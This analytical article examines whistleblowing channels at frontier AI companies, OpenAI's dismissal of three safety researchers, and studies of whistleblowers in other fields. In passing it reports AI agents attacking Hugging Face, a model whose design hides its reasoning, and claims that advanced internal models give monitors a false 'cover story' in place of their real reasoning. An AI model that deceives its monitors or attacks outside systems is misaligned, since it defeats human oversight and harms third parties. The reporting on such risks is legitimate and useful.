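AIWI also interviewed current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected an official report to have subtle, indirect consequences and thought outright dismissal less likely. AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and employees who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may trust their employer less than their colleagues do, so the interviews cannot establish how common such distrust is. They also took place before SB 53 required an anonymous process.

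### When the legal department handles reports

OpenAI's legal team would also have to defend the company against a complaint, which Transformer considers a major conflict of interest. Suppose an engineer reports that the company suppressed a test in which its model failed nine of 14 checks. The lawyers will want to know whether this is true, but their client is the company, so they also have to limit its liability. They may advise managers to put little in writing, or run the investigation in a way that lets the company claim legal privilege over the findings. If a manager later dismisses the engineer, the same department that read the report will defend the dismissal.

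The conflict is even greater when a report is anonymous. Security staff may need the legal department's approval to search the access logs for whoever wrote it, and the legal department has its own reasons to want to know who might become a witness.

Lawyers may also have approved the practice an employee wants to report. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. At a company whose lawyers also receive whistleblowers' reports, an employee who objected to such a document would be complaining to a department that had approved it.

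Involving lawyers still has advantages, because they know the rules against retaliation, can order staff to preserve documents, and are used to keeping secrets. A company could keep these advantages and reduce the conflict by sending reports to an outside law firm that answers to the board. Hiring a hotline supplier does less to reduce the conflict, because the supplier normally passes the report to the company, where someone still has to read it and decide what to do.

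Transformer also found OpenAI's policy rather general, with little detail about the protection it guarantees. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those it dismisses could lose large future payouts.

### The companies' case for internal reports

A manager who receives a warning can postpone a release the same day, while the EU's AI Office has seven working days just to confirm that it has received a report.

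Colleagues also have the context to check whether the nine failures indicate a dangerous ability or a fault in the test software, which an outside expert with only a vague description of the tests cannot do. An internal report may therefore clear up a false alarm within an hour, before it harms anyone's reputation.

The third reason is security. A full account of a safety problem may explain how a model works, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know. According to Transformer, executives fear that staff will use whistleblowing as a cover for releasing trade secrets. OpenAI had particular cause for caution in autumn 2026 because, as Free Press Journal reported, police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

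Koch agrees with part of this argument. He told Transformer that well-run internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks before they become crises, and that published policies make staff more likely to raise concerns with the company before going to a regulator or a reporter.

But speed helps only if the person who receives the warning acts on it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The two reportedly said that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that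 account is right, the warning came early and reached people who understood it, but they put the release schedule first.

### Comparing anonymous and named reports

A company could show how well its channel works by publishing how often its investigations confirm reports, with separate rates for anonymous and named reports. No such figures are publicly known for any frontier AI company. A lower confirmation rate for anonymous reports would not prove that the people who made them were less truthful.

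In an invented example, a company receives 100 named and 100 anonymous reports, and 60 in each group are true. Investigators confirm 80% of the true named reports because they can question the sources. They confirm only half of the true anonymous ones because they cannot ask the sources where to look. The published confirmation rates would be 48% for named reports and 30% for anonymous ones, although both groups were equally reliable. If a two-way anonymous inbox let investigators ask questions and raised the confirmed share of true anonymous reports to 65%, the anonymous rate would rise to 39%.

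The company also decides what counts as a confirmed report. If managers knowingly accepted a dangerous result, an investigator might record the engineer's report as unsubstantiated because the company's rules allowed their decision.

### OpenAI's account of the dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang managed programmes on the safety team. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. None of the three was an anonymous source, and no published account describes them using the company's hotline.

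An OpenAI spokesperson said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

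Most of the further detail in press reports comes from The Wall Street Journal. The inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for humans to see. According to Free Press Journal, security staff called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin reports that OpenAI found their Signal chats with him were set to delete messages after a certain time.

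### The researchers' accounts

Each of the three described a different reason for the dismissal.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |
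| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies, with the knowledge of senior staff |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him the reason only orally. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Wang says that the executive's emails appeared mixed with her own, that she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes. Balesni's project was about commitments by AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he regularly consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

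All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their efforts to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They had heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI never raised it with them.

A central disagreement is over what the rules were. OpenAI stated on 9 October that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. The written rules in force that summer and the messages would help greatly to settle the matter, but neither is public, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's accusation. The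 company's silence doesn't show that the researchers are right, because it may have evidence that it cannot disclose without revealing more secrets or private information about former staff.

### METR's part in the dispute

It is also unclear who allegedly received the information. Korbak says his dismissal was about METR, but the press reports focus on Greenblatt, who did not work there. The first reports referred only to a "third-party AI safety organization" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

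In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), makes one of the main criticisms of OpenAI, that it promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The charge is serious if the information went to METR with the company's permission, but much weaker if somebody sent model designs to a researcher elsewhere who had no agreement with OpenAI. Even in the first case, OpenAI could have objected to what Korbak told METR or how he did so, rather than to the contact itself.

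### The letter about a chilling effect

On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They feared that the suddenness of the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

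OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The House Democrats asked the company to answer by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI is not known to have published any answers.

The dismissals could plausibly discourage colleagues from reporting concerns whichever side is right, since colleagues react to what they believe happened. But nobody has published a measurement of this effect. Comparing the number of internal reports before and after 1 October would give some evidence, although a fall could also mean that staff had fewer problems to report.

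### Risks of working in the open

The case did not involve an anonymous report, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's anonymous hotline protects people. It does show how exposed an employee can be when the job includes contact with outsiders. OpenAI already knew that Korbak talked to METR, so it did not need stylometry or its leak-search tool to find out. The only question was whether he had done it properly.

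Anyone holding an unlocked phone can read the Signal messages on it, as the reported phone checks also show. The disappearing messages setting deletes old text, but the setting and the contact's name can remain visible. In this case the setting apparently added to the suspicion, though many people use it for ordinary privacy. An employee can refuse to unlock a personal phone, but the employer may find the refusal suspicious too.

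The three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny, according to Free Press Journal's summary of the Journal's report. An employer looking for the source of an article about less readable models might start with the people who cared most about the subject. If the researchers' denial is true, someone else was the source and may still be unidentified.

Reporting to an outside evaluator through the proper channel may not bring legal protection either, even when the company has invited the evaluator in, because SB 53 does not list evaluators such as METR as recipients of reports.

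### Thirty whistleblowers in other fields

Whistleblowers in other industries have often reported to their employer first and to outsiders later. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 25 made their last report to someone outside.

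| | Number of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 17–20 |
| Lost their job unfairly | 6–9 |
| Suffered damage to their career | 13–17 |
| Sought anonymity | 4 |
| Sought anonymity and were later identified | 2 |

The figures are ranges because the facts were unclear in some cases. The lower figure excludes all of these cases, and the higher one includes them.

Of the 17 people whose expectations Beri and Baker could judge, 12 had doubted that a report would lead to action. A company that wants to hear about problems first therefore has to convince staff both that it will act on their reports and that it will not punish them for reporting.

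All four who sought anonymity had it at first. Investigators later identified two of them, Reality Winner and the WikiLeaks source Chelsea Manning. The source of the Panama Papers, a large leak about offshore companies, remains unknown. Four cases are too few to estimate the risk of being identified, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

The sample is also a poor guide to how often people choose anonymity. Beri and Baker note that lists of famous whistleblowers are likely to leave out people whose names nobody knows. They also suggest that extreme stress may have kept some whistleblowers from planning how to stay anonymous, and that others may have gone public because retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to recognise.

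The same selection makes internal channels look worse than they are. When a manager fixes a problem after a quiet conversation, the employee who raised it doesn't become a notable whistleblower, so the case never reaches such a list. The dataset can show what happened to people whose cases became public, but not how many others had their concerns resolved when they first raised them.

In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so a person who spent six months on internal reports could still stop much of the harm. An engineer at an AI company may have less time, for example if they are worried about next week's release.

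### AI insiders who go to reporters

AIWI reviewed more than 70 AI safety cases and published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company. AIWI found some change at the company in every case, but the results for the whistleblowers themselves varied. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two lawsuits and about £10,000 in compensation but was still unemployed.

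The 16 anonymous disclosures all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI, perhaps partly because reporters follow these two companies closely. In AIWI's view, anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. That may be true, but AIWI compared one year of news stories with six cases that unfolded over much longer periods. It also relied on public sources, so it could not count people who successfully used a hotline or went quietly to a regulator.

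AIWI also concluded that in each anonymous case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. It did not ask the companies for their accounts, and outsiders usually cannot tell what an unnamed person had tried before contacting a reporter. xAI's safety team reportedly raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material, without result.

An Axios report from November 2026 shows how insiders can speak to a journalist as part of a group. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit before safety.

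OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. One of Anthropic's senior safety researchers had already warned publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. This was less risky than it might seem, because he was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

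The number of sources makes it less likely that Mills was reporting one person's grievance, although colleagues may repeat the same rumour. It also protects the sources, because if hundreds of employees share a worry, an employer that searches Slack for it will get hundreds of names. Some details in the article, such as the claim that the most advanced internal models give monitors a false "cover story" in place of their real reasoning, are riskier because fewer people will have known them.
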